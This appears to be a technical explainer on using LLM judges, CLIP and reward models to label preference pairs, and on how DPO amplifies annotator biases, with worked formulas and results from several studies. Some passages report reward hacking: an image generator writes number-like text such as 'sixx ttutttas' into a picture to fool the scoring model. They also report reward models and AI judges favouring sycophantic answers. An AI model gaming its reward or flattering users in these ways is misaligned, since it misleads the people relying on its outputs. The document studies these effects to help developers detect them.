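A developer with an open judge can use the judge's internal state after it has read the question and both answers, as a middle option between an embedding and a written verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, save this state just before the judge would write its verdict, once for each order of the answers. They reduce it to 48 numbers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from them, without changing the judge's weights.

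Probing saves compute because the judge generates no text, but each pair still needs two passes through the judge, so a probe takes more compute than an embedding. The method also doesn't work with most paid judges, because their providers don't reveal the models' internal states.

The next table shows the average agreement between 50 open judges and people on six of the study's eight benchmarks. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks more attractive. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

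| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Anthropic's data | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

On LLMBar the judges' verdicts were worse than chance, while the probe was right about 85% of the time. Much of the improvement could come from length, because the better answer on this benchmark is usually the shorter one. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, against 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' internal states contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect. Where length predicted little, the probe was barely more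 accurate than the verdicts, and on Anthropic's data it was slightly less accurate.

Preference pairs labelled by the probe also trained better models than pairs labelled by the verdicts, though mostly in the same circumstances. The researchers used DPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, then measured how often it ranked held-out pairs as people had. On LLMBar, it agreed with people on 46.3% of pairs when trained on the verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%. The LLMBar test had only 80 pairs, and the comparison doesn't control for length, so the trained model may have learned partly to favour short answers.

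A probe needs human labels from the kind of pair it will be used on. A probe trained on LLMBar did 29 percentage points worse on RewardBench 2 than the judge's verdict. Before training a probe, a developer can check whether it is likely to help by testing how well length alone predicts the human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training one if length predicts more than about 75% of them, and otherwise calling the judge on each pair in both orders. They derived this threshold from the same eight benchmarks, so it may not hold elsewhere.

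When labels are scarce, fine-tuning the judge sometimes works better than training a probe on a frozen one. With 256 human labels per benchmark, probes averaged 63.4% over four judges and three benchmarks, while fine-tuning the judges with LoRA reached 72.4%. In another test, with 3,349 labels, a probe beat full fine-tuning of a 24-billion-parameter judge by 75.3% to 65.9%, but the researchers hadn't tuned the fine-tuning settings. At 50 cents each, 256 labels cost $128, and a developer can use them to try both methods and keep whichever agrees with people more often on a held-out set.

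## How an annotator's preferences reach the trained model

A small scorer and a language model trained with DPO both learn an annotator's preference for long answers along with its judgments of quality. DPO can also make a preference much stronger in the model than it was in the labels.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Rearranging the earlier formula for an output's reward at DPO's optimum shows that the trained model is the frozen copy with its probabilities reweighted by the annotator's rewards:

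$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward that the annotator's choices imply for output $y$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. For two outputs to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

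Suppose the annotator gives an extra reward of $b$ to any answer with a bulleted list, whether or not the list helps. Training then multiplies the odds of an answer with a list, relative to an equally good answer without one, by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $b$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

A bias of 0.2 is hard to notice in the labels because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks the list in only $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, of pairs whose answers are otherwise equally good. But if the original model used lists in 20% of its answers, the trained model would use them in 65%. The next table gives the same calculation for other biases and for a higher β.

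| How often the annotator picks the list | Answers with lists after training, β = 0.1 | Answers with lists after training, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 27% | 22% |
| 55% | 65% | 33% |
| 60% | 94% | 49% |

DPO amplifies preferences that people share in the same way, which is how it improves a model. A higher β weakens the bias but also weakens everything the developer wanted the model to learn. The table describes the optimum, but a real run is often a single pass over the data and may stop well short of it.

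A small bias in an embedding model's scores can have this effect, because the answer with the higher cosine wins however small the gap. Suppose the difference between two answers' cosines is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and including a list adds 0.005 to an answer's cosine. The answer with the list then wins about 60% of the time.

### Why random errors do less harm

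Random errors weaken a preference but reverse it only if more than half the labels are wrong. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, and a careless annotator flips 20% of the labels at random. The preferred answer still wins 62% of the time. At the optimum with β at 0.1, its odds grow about 130-fold, compared with about 4,800-fold without the errors, so the model still strongly favours it.

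An annotator's bias can reverse the ranking of two answers. If the annotator adds 0.2 for the better answer's quality and 0.3 for the worse answer's list, the worse answer scores 0.1 higher. The annotator prefers it in only 52.5% of comparisons, but training multiplies its odds by $e^1$, or about 2.7.

An annotator's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are random or consistently favour one feature. Suppose exactly one answer in each of 100 pairs has a list, and the list is in the better answer half the time. An annotator that makes 16 random errors will pick the list about 50 times, so the model wouldn't learn to write more lists. An annotator that makes only six errors, all in favour of lists, will pick the list 56 times. If the model learned nothing else from these pairs, training on the more accurate annotator's labels would multiply the odds of a list by about 11.

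### Do judges pass on a taste for their own writing?

AI judges tend to favour their own answers, and a model trained on their verdicts can learn the same preference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this teacher preference bias in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, to act as a judge, using GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations. They then repeated the training with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same pairs of answers.

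The main test was a filtered version of OffsetBias, a dataset in which GPT-4 deliberately wrote the worse answer in each pair, for example by following a misleading instruction or including factual errors. Another model wrote the better answer, so a judge that overrates GPT-4's writing will get a low score. The table also gives each judge's agreement with people on two ordinary benchmarks.

| Source of Mistral's training data | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
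|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 57.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9% | 69.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% | 58.3% |

The judge trained on GPT-4's data agreed with people most often on ordinary pairs, but it was also the most likely to mistake GPT-4's bad answers for good ones. A developer who checked only the ordinary benchmarks would have missed this problem.

The labels' contribution to this effect is less clear. Liu and colleagues also trained on only the pairs where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same answer, so the two training sets differed only in their explanations. The gap on OffsetBias shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points, which suggests that the explanations carried more than half of the bias. With another source of training data, however, the gap rose from 6.1 to 7.3 points when the labels matched. DPO uses labels without explanations, so a model trained on GPT-4's preference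 pairs might adopt GPT-4's preferences less strongly than these judges did.

The proposed remedy brings in a second, unrelated model as an assistant. It has three steps:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs as GPT-4. Training a small model with DPO on pairs where the two agree gives an implied reward for every answer, and only pairs with a large enough difference in reward stay in the data.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to take them into account.
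3. The new judge trains on the remaining pairs and the rewritten explanations.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. The first step alone, the one a developer of preference pairs could use, raised it to 27.4%. Mixing the two models' training data raised it only to 19.4%. Even the best version picked GPT-4's deliberately bad answer more often than not. The result also depended heavily on the cut-off in the first step, with accuracy of 39.1% at a cut-off of 5, 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10.

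These experiments trained judges rather than chatbots. A chatbot could inherit the same preference if its training pairs include the judge's own answers, as they did in the rounds labelled by GPT-4 in *Direct Nash Optimization*. When both answers come from the model being trained, the judge can only favour the one that happens to sound more like its own.

### How reward models exaggerate patterns in their data

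*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of such tastes in reward models' training data. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote each answer again to remove it. Both versions in a pair had therefore been rewritten by GPT-4o and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

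The researchers compared these judgments with the choices of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. A strong preference is a bias only to the extent that people don't share it. For example, the models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the structure too.

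In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. If jargon were unrelated to quality, training a model with DPO on pairs like these at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds of using jargon by almost six. But answers with jargon may also contain more expert knowledge, so some of the preference for them could reflect real quality.

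The reward models seem to have learned the feature instead of the quality that came with it. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with being chosen by the reward models and −0.12 with being chosen by people. These correlations don't prove that the skewed data caused the difference, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the data. They added pairs in which the original chosen answer beat a version of the rejected one with extra jargon, padding or another of the features. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

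The correction went too far for features that people didn't mind. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% over list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% over sycophancy. Developers could fine-tune an embedding model in much the same way, as Blair and colleagues did with opposed opinions, but they should first check that people dislike the feature or at least don't care about it.

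### A more accurate annotator, but a worse model

In *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the annotator with the better test score produced the worse model. Two open models rated the same answers to the same prompts. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had scored 94.3% on RewardBench, while Llama 3.1 70B, prompted as a judge, had scored 84.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 30,000 pairs from each annotator. The chatbot trained on Llama's labels did better on all six benchmarks, by an average of 1.4 points.

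He and colleagues suggest that a generative model captures the overall quality of an answer better. Annotator bias is another possible explanation. The Skywork model appears to be one of the four that exaggerated jargon and vagueness in the rewriting experiment, and RewardBench might not penalise that. Several of the six benchmarks use AI judges, which may share Llama's preferences, but that overlap can't explain Llama's lead on the benchmarks that check answers automatically. The experiment compared only two annotators, and 1.4 points is a small difference.

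The wording of the judge's prompt made a larger difference. When Llama scored one answer at a time under a short instruction, the trained chatbots averaged 43.5 over five benchmarks. When it scored two answers together, the average was 41.5, and adding detailed guidelines and explanations reduced it to 40.3. Averaging five scores, which should cancel out some random errors, also did worse than taking a single score.

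A benchmark of preference pairs is useful for rejecting poor annotators, but not for choosing between two good ones. If the choice matters, a developer should train a small model on each annotator's labels and have people compare the resulting models.

### Image scorers and the pictures they favour

Image generation makes an annotator's taste easy to see. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, with several automatic scorers. The method calculates how each of the generator's weights affects the score of the finished image, then changes the weights to raise that score, without using preference pairs. This optimizes the score more directly than DPO does, so it probably exaggerates each scorer's preferences.

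Three of the scorers were an aesthetic predictor from LAION, Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore. The generator produced clearly different pictures from the same prompts depending on which scorer was used to train it. HPSv2 led to bright colours and made the images less like photographs. With the aesthetic predictor, the pictures improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time.

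The table gives the average HPSv2 score on a standard set of prompts. SDXL is a newer and much larger generator that was not trained on either scorer.

| Image generator | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.270 |
| SDXL Base 0.9 | 0.277 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on PickScore | 0.287 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on HPSv2 | 0.354 |

Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by about 11 times the difference between Stable Diffusion and SDXL. The pictures are unlikely to have improved nearly that much. Training on PickScore raised that score only a fifth as much, even though both scorers were trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Most of the gain from training on HPSv2 was therefore specific to HPSv2. Some of it may be an improvement that PickScore doesn't detect, but much of it probably reflects preferences that most people don't share.

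Plain CLIP similarity did worse. In a brief experiment, Clark and colleagues scored each image by the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and the prompt's. The score rose as intended, but after many training steps the images looked worse. This is unsurprising, since CLIP wasn't trained on judgments of quality.

The generator also followed these preferences on prompts where they were inappropriate. After training on human preference scores, it added elaborate detail even when the prompt was for a simple drawing. An annotator that usually rewards detail can cause this without having seen such a prompt, because the generator applies what it learned to all prompts.

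### Artefacts under a similarity reward

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports stranger ways for a generator to raise its score. LLaVA, the image-reading model from the captioning experiments, described each generated picture, and BERTScore recall measured how well the description covered the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".

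The pictures became much closer to their prompts, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals doing human activities appear mostly in cartoons in the generator's original training data, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. In the second case, the cartoon style would be an artefact that helps LLaVA recognise the picture without improving it for a person who wanted a photograph.

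Prompts that asked for a number of animals produced a clearer artefact. The generator learned to write text resembling the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently read the writing and described six turtles, so the picture got a high score. BERTScore couldn't detect the error because it compares texts and never receives the picture.

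DPO on a fixed set of pairs is less likely to find such tricks. It can only reward an artefact that already occurs in some outputs, and it multiplies the original odds instead of searching for the highest score. If one picture in 10,000 contains the artefact and the bias is 0.2, as in the earlier example, one round of DPO raises the share only to about 7 in 10,000.

Repeated rounds are riskier. TangoFlux, for example, replaces the frozen copy with the latest model after each round, so the same bias multiplies the odds again. Five rounds would multiply them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the artefact would appear in about 69% of outputs. This assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which is unlikely at first because only about four of 20,000 pairs would contain the artefact. But by the third or fourth round, the model would have plenty of examples to learn from.

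### Which of CLIP's weaknesses survive training

CLIP has three weaknesses that could affect a model trained on its labels, though not all in the same way. It gives images with writing in them overly high scores, its scores depend little on word order, and they usually don't reflect the end of a long text.

Text in an image can mislead the annotator. In the captioning work, CLIP gave its highest scores to images of text, and in the turtle example, a generator learned to exploit a similar weakness. The annotator in that example was LLaVA, but LLaVA processes images through a CLIP model, so CLIP may well be part of the cause.

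If an annotator is weak on word order, the model trained on its labels mostly keeps its own word-order mistakes. An annotator that gives nearly the same score to "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" produces labels that don't push the model towards either. The best evidence of what happens after training comes from audio, where Tango 2's rate of ordering errors barely changed after training on pairs that CLAP had filtered. This fits the idea that a model can't learn a distinction its annotator doesn't make, although CLAP is a different embedding model from CLIP.

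Long texts have not had a comparable test, because CLIP-DPO left out long captions. If a developer kept them, training would not reward accuracy beyond the part that CLIP reads, and the model might learn to put everything CLIP scores highly at the start.

### Open embedding models trained by paid ones

A paid judge can still influence an open embedding model through its training data. *Little Giants* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open embedding model trained on 920,000 synthetic examples. A small open language model wrote the examples, but its training relied on GPT-4 throughout. GPT-4 generated the tasks, wrote the first examples for the small model to imitate, and picked the best and worst of its later attempts as preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4 also corrected some of those attempts to train a second model that revises the data.

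This method used less than a tenth as many GPT calls as E5-mistral, another open embedding model. GPT-4 generated about three-quarters of E5-mistral's synthetic training data, and GPT-3.5 generated the rest. A developer who labels pairs with either model makes no paid calls, but others made paid GPT calls to build the model.

How much the embedding model inherits GPT-4's preferences is unclear. Each synthetic example contains a query, a matching document and a hard negative. If the same model writes both documents, its style can't distinguish the right one from the wrong one, so training on them should do little to make the embedding model favour that style. The embedding model is more likely to inherit GPT-4's judgements about which texts belong together. The preference pairs had a small effect. On a benchmark of 56 embedding tasks, the model scored 63.2 with all the steps and 62.8 without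 the DPO step.

LLM-jp-4's developers would probably have to reject labels from these embedding models too, under the licensing rule they applied to datasets. An embedding model's card may not mention a paid model, so a developer who cares about licensing would also need to read the paper on the training data.

### When the metric and the annotator are related

Shared ancestry also affects evaluation. Most of the automatic scorers for images build on CLIP:

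| Scorer | How it uses CLIP | Human data added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Compares the image and prompt vectors | None |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Feeds CLIP's image vector to a small predictor | 176,000 ratings of images |
| HPSv2 | Fine-tunes OpenCLIP-H | Choices between two images for a prompt |
| PickScore | Fine-tunes OpenCLIP-H | Choices by users of an image-generation website |

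If a developer labels pairs with CLIP and then reports a higher PickScore, that score isn't independent of the labels. Suppose CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that contain written words, and PickScore has inherited some of this bias. Training could then raise both scores without improving the pictures. The same problem affects the audio results, where researchers trained with one CLAP model and tested with another.

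Related scorers can still disagree, as HPSv2 and PickScore did, because training on human labels changes a scorer substantially. A related metric is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If it doesn't improve, the gain on the annotator's own score is suspect, but if it does, the two scorers may share a bias.

### Auditing the labels before training

Developers can look for an annotator's biases before they train anything. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide an open toolkit for this. For each pair, a language model decides which answer shows more of a trait, such as being more verbose or more formal. The toolkit then compares these decisions with the preference labels and calculates

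$$\text{strength} = \text{relevance} \times \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5}$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers, and $p_o$ is how often the preferred answer in those pairs is the one with more of the trait. If one answer is clearly wordier in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the annotator prefers it in 390 of them, relevance is 0.6, $p_o$ is 0.65 and the strength is 0.18. Negative values mean that the annotator tends to avoid the trait.

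In votes from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, and factual correctness only 0.11. The toolkit also compared five sets of labels for MultiPref, a dataset labelled by both people and an AI judge.

| Trait | Two experts | Two non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
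| More formal | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all three traits more than the people did, though its preference for verbosity was very close to that of the non-experts. Whether this counts as annotator bias depends on whose preferences the developer wants.

Small differences in this table can matter. If one answer were wordier in every pair, strengths of 0.30 and 0.38 would mean the first expert chose the wordier answer 65% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 69%. With β at 0.1, the formula for the optimum implies that replacing the expert with GPT-4 Turbo would multiply the trained model's odds of giving a wordy answer by about six.

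The toolkit works on text and uses another model to recognise traits, so that model's mistakes affect the result. It also finds correlations, not causes. Findeis and colleagues point out that a trait may score highly because it often occurs with another trait that the annotator actually prefers.

Rewriting answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence because only one feature changes. It suits embedding models because scoring the rewritten pairs costs almost nothing, so a developer can test thousands of them. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, too large to detect a 55% preference. With 2,000, it is about two. Useful features to test include brand names, headings, words copied from the reference and, for images, text in the picture. People still have to judge a sample of the pairs to show whether they share the embedding model's preference.

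### Evaluating the result with an unrelated annotator

After training, a second scorer can help detect artefacts that the first one rewarded. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to measure how well the improvement carried over. They compared three ways to limit overfitting to HPSv2: stopping early, penalising changes to the model's predictions, and shrinking the changes to its weights after training. Shrinking the weight changes worked best. Like a higher β, it also removes some wanted changes, but a developer can try several settings without retraining.

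PickScore is too closely related to HPSv2 to be an ideal check. A model with no CLIP component, or a program that counts the turtles, would be better. Evaluators from different developers can also share biases. In the study of flattery and vagueness, the judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Replacing one of these judges with another wouldn't reveal that a model had learned to flatter its users, so a sample of human comparisons is still necessary.

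The developer should also check the results for each kind of prompt separately. Black and colleagues used a scorer called ImageReward to train one generator on four prompts, and checked the generator's images with LAION's aesthetic predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images, a sign of over-optimisation that an average over all four prompts could have hidden.

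## Image preferences labelled by CLIP and corrected with human labels

If people have labelled some of the pairs in a dataset, a developer can measure an automatic annotator's errors on those pairs and correct for them when training on the rest. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators. It starts from FiFA, a set of 5,000 pairs of generated images with human labels, and hides three-quarters of the labels. An automatic annotator labels those 3,750 pairs, and the remaining 1,250 show how its choices differ from people's.

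The researchers tried CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open language model that reads images. On held-out pairs, Qwen agreed with people just over 80% of the time and CLIP about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

### Why CLIP does worse here than on captions

In the captioning pilot, CLIP scored an image's true caption above one with an invented object in 83% of cases. In an image pair, by contrast, both images come from the same prompt, so both usually show more or less what it describes. People then choose between them by lighting, realism or the shape of a hand, which few prompts mention.

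The earlier formula for an ideal scorer trained like CLIP, $\log\,[p(y \mid x)/p(y)]$, points the same way. Both images share the prompt $y$, so $p(y)$ cancels, and the difference between their scores is

$$s(x_1, y) - s(x_0, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x_1)}{p(y \mid x_0)}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is how often people would use the prompt as a caption for that image. People might caption a clumsy picture of a castle and a beautiful one "a castle" equally often. The better picture can even lose. If people would write "a castle" under a plain picture 20% of the time, but under a detailed one only 5% of the time because they would usually mention the moat and the sunset, the plain picture gets the higher score.

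CLIP's accuracy on different kinds of pair fits this explanation. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) uses three images per prompt, ranked by preference. CLIP scored the middle image above the worst 64.3% of the time, but the best above the middle only 52.8% of the time. An aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, was right 50.9% of the time on the first comparison and 77.8% on the second. Matching the prompt seems to distinguish poor images from adequate ones, while appearance distinguishes adequate images from good ones.

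*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared several scorers with people's choices on four sets of image pairs. The table shows three scorers that use CLIP in different ways.

| Test set | Cosine with the prompt | Aesthetic predictor on CLIP's image vector | CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% | 63.9% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 82.3% |
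| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% | 63.5% |

The aesthetic predictor beat the cosine by more than 11 points on HPDv2 and HPDv3. CLIP's image vectors therefore contain useful information about appearance, but comparing them with the prompt makes little use of it. *Human Preference Score* (2023) reported that the CLIP score isn't sensitive to an image's aesthetic quality. HPDv3 includes pictures from newer generators and high-quality photographs, which may be why CLIP did worst there. As generators get better at following prompts, fewer pairs will differ in how well the images match the prompt.

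The 50% that Pham and colleagues report is low even for CLIP. FiFA's pairs come from Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, and the CLIP model that Ma and colleagues tested reached 61% on Pick-a-Pic and 65% on HPDv2. A different CLIP model or FiFA's filtering of the pairs could explain the gap.

CLIP is still useful for judging only whether an image matches its prompt. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), which uses ratings of prompt alignment, choosing the image with the highest cosine gave a below-average image for 28.0% of prompts, compared with 36.3% for an AI judge.

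### The corrected loss

Call the two images in a pair 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if people prefer image 1 and 0 if they prefer image 0, and let $\hat z$ be the automatic annotator's label for the same pair. Let $q$ be the probability, according to the model in training, that image 1 is better. As in TangoFlux, it comes from the model's prediction errors:

$$q = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x_0) - h(x_1)]\big)$$

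where $h$ is again the model's error minus that of its frozen copy. The DPO loss for a pair is then the cross-entropy

$$\ell(q, z) = -z \log q - (1 - z)\log(1 - q)$$

which equals $-\log q$ when people prefer image 1 and $-\log(1-q)$ when they prefer image 0. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward the model for ranking the pair wrongly whenever $z$ is 0.)

With $N$ pairs in total and human labels for a set $H$ of $n$ pairs, the corrected loss is

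$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(q_i, \hat z_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in H}\big[\ell(q_i, z_i) - \ell(q_i, \hat z_i)\big]$$

The first term uses automatic labels for every pair, including those that people labelled. The second term estimates how much the loss would change if human labels replaced the automatic ones.

This loss is unbiased if $H$ is a random sample of the $N$ pairs. To see why, hold the model's weights fixed, so that each $q_i$ is a fixed number. Write $A(\hat z)$ for the average loss over all $N$ pairs with automatic labels, and $A(z)$ for the average with human labels. The expected average over a random sample equals the average over the whole set, so

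$$\mathbb{E}[L] = A(\hat z) + A(z) - A(\hat z) = A(z)$$

which is the loss the developer would have if people had labelled everything. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the annotator is, so it holds for CLIP at 50% as well as for Qwen at 80%.

However, the loss on the human-labelled pairs alone is also unbiased, by the same argument. Adding CLIP's labels therefore helps only if it makes the estimate less noisy.

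The annotator also must not have learned from the human labels used to correct it. If it had memorised them, the second term would be zero and its errors on the other pairs would go uncorrected. Pham and colleagues tried the generator's own ranking as the annotator, which has this problem, and recommend a separate pretrained model instead.

### Targets above 1 and below 0

The cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the terms for each pair combine into a single cross-entropy with an adjusted label, or target. For a pair without a human label, the target is $\hat z$. For a pair with one, it is

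$$t = \hat z + \frac{N}{n}(z - \hat z)$$

With 1,250 human labels and 5,000 pairs in total, $N/n$ is 4.

| People prefer | Annotator prefers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Image 1 | 1 |
| Image 1 | Image 0 | 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4 |
| Image 0 | Image 1 | 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3 |
| Image 0 | Image 0 | 0 |

These extreme targets make up for the automatic annotator's mistakes on pairs that people haven't labelled. Suppose people would prefer image 1 in all of 400 similar pairs but have labelled only 100, and the annotator is right 80% of the time. Of the 100 human-labelled pairs, 80 have a target of 1 and 20 have a target of 4, which add up to 160. Of the other 300, 240 have a target of 1 and 60 have a target of 0, which add up to 240. The average over all 400 pairs is 1, the same as with 400 human labels. Simply mixing the human and automatic labels would give an average of 0.85.

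Corrected pairs also have a much stronger effect on training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's margin, the number inside $\sigma$, is $q - t$. At the start $q$ is 0.5, so the gradient has size 0.5 for an ordinary pair with a target of 1 and 3.5 for a corrected pair with a target of 4. As $q$ approaches 1, the ordinary pair's gradient shrinks to 0, but the corrected pair's only shrinks to 3.

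The model could therefore memorise the corrected pairs during long training. Pham and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or about 26 passes through the data. About 250 human-labelled pairs would have extreme targets with Qwen as the annotator, and about 625 with CLIP.

### Results with CLIP and Qwen

Pham and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on FiFA, then repeated the experiment with pairs from HPDv2. The next table gives the average PickScore of images that these models made from 1,632 test prompts.

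| Labels used in training | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP, uncorrected | 21.46 | 22.50 | 21.53 | 22.45 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP, corrected | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
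| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

Adding CLIP's labels without the correction lowered the score in all four cases. With the correction, CLIP's labels did no better than the human-labelled quarter alone in three cases. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA, the score rose from 21.76 to 21.90, slightly above the result with 5,000 human labels. Corrected Qwen labels gave higher scores than the human-labelled quarter alone in every case, though the gains on HPDv2 were only 0.05 and 0.07.

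CLIP's labels probably didn't cause the gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In another experiment, Pham and colleagues made artificial labels by randomly flipping 20% of the human ones. With the correction, these labels led to a score of 21.72, below both the human-labelled quarter alone and the corrected CLIP labels. Labels that are 80% right contain more information than coin flips, so a gap of 0.18 in the wrong direction suggests that something other than label quality can change the score by this much.

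Chance in training is one possibility. Pham and colleagues repeated their tests with 15 random seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.01, but they seem to have retested the same trained models rather than retrained them.

Without the correction, the random errors did more harm than Qwen's (21.49 against 21.71), although both sets of labels were about 80% right. Consistent errors can still be more dangerous, as noted earlier, because this result may depend on which pairs were mislabelled. Qwen's mistakes may fall mostly on pairs where people barely prefer one image over the other, while random flips also affect pairs where the preference is clear.

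### More Qwen labels didn't help

Pham and colleagues also kept the 1,250 human labels and added more and more pairs labelled by Qwen, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 each time.

| Qwen labels | Correction weight, $N/n$ | PickScore, uncorrected | PickScore, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 4 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 8 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 32 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 80 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

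Without the correction, the score peaked at 8,800 Qwen labels and then fell below the score from human labels alone. Extra labels from the same annotator repeat its errors and make the human labels a smaller share of the data. With the correction, the scores stayed nearly flat. At the largest size, a disagreement between Qwen and a person produces a target of 80 or −79.

### How much a higher PickScore means

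These differences are small. Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL with the same 1,250 human labels raised the PickScore by 0.81, almost six times the gain from corrected CLIP labels. PickScore is a Bradley–Terry model, so if its published units are log-odds, a lead of 0.14 means winning about 53% of comparisons.

PickScore is also related to CLIP. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained it on choices from the dataset that supplied some of FiFA's pairs. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PickScore agreed with people on 70.5% of pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 65.6% from HPDv3.

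Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images from the finished models for 200 prompts. On general preference and visual appeal, it chose the model trained with corrected Qwen labels about 57% of the time and the one trained on 5,000 human labels between 27% and 31% of the time. However, the two models had almost the same PickScore, and no people compared the finished models.

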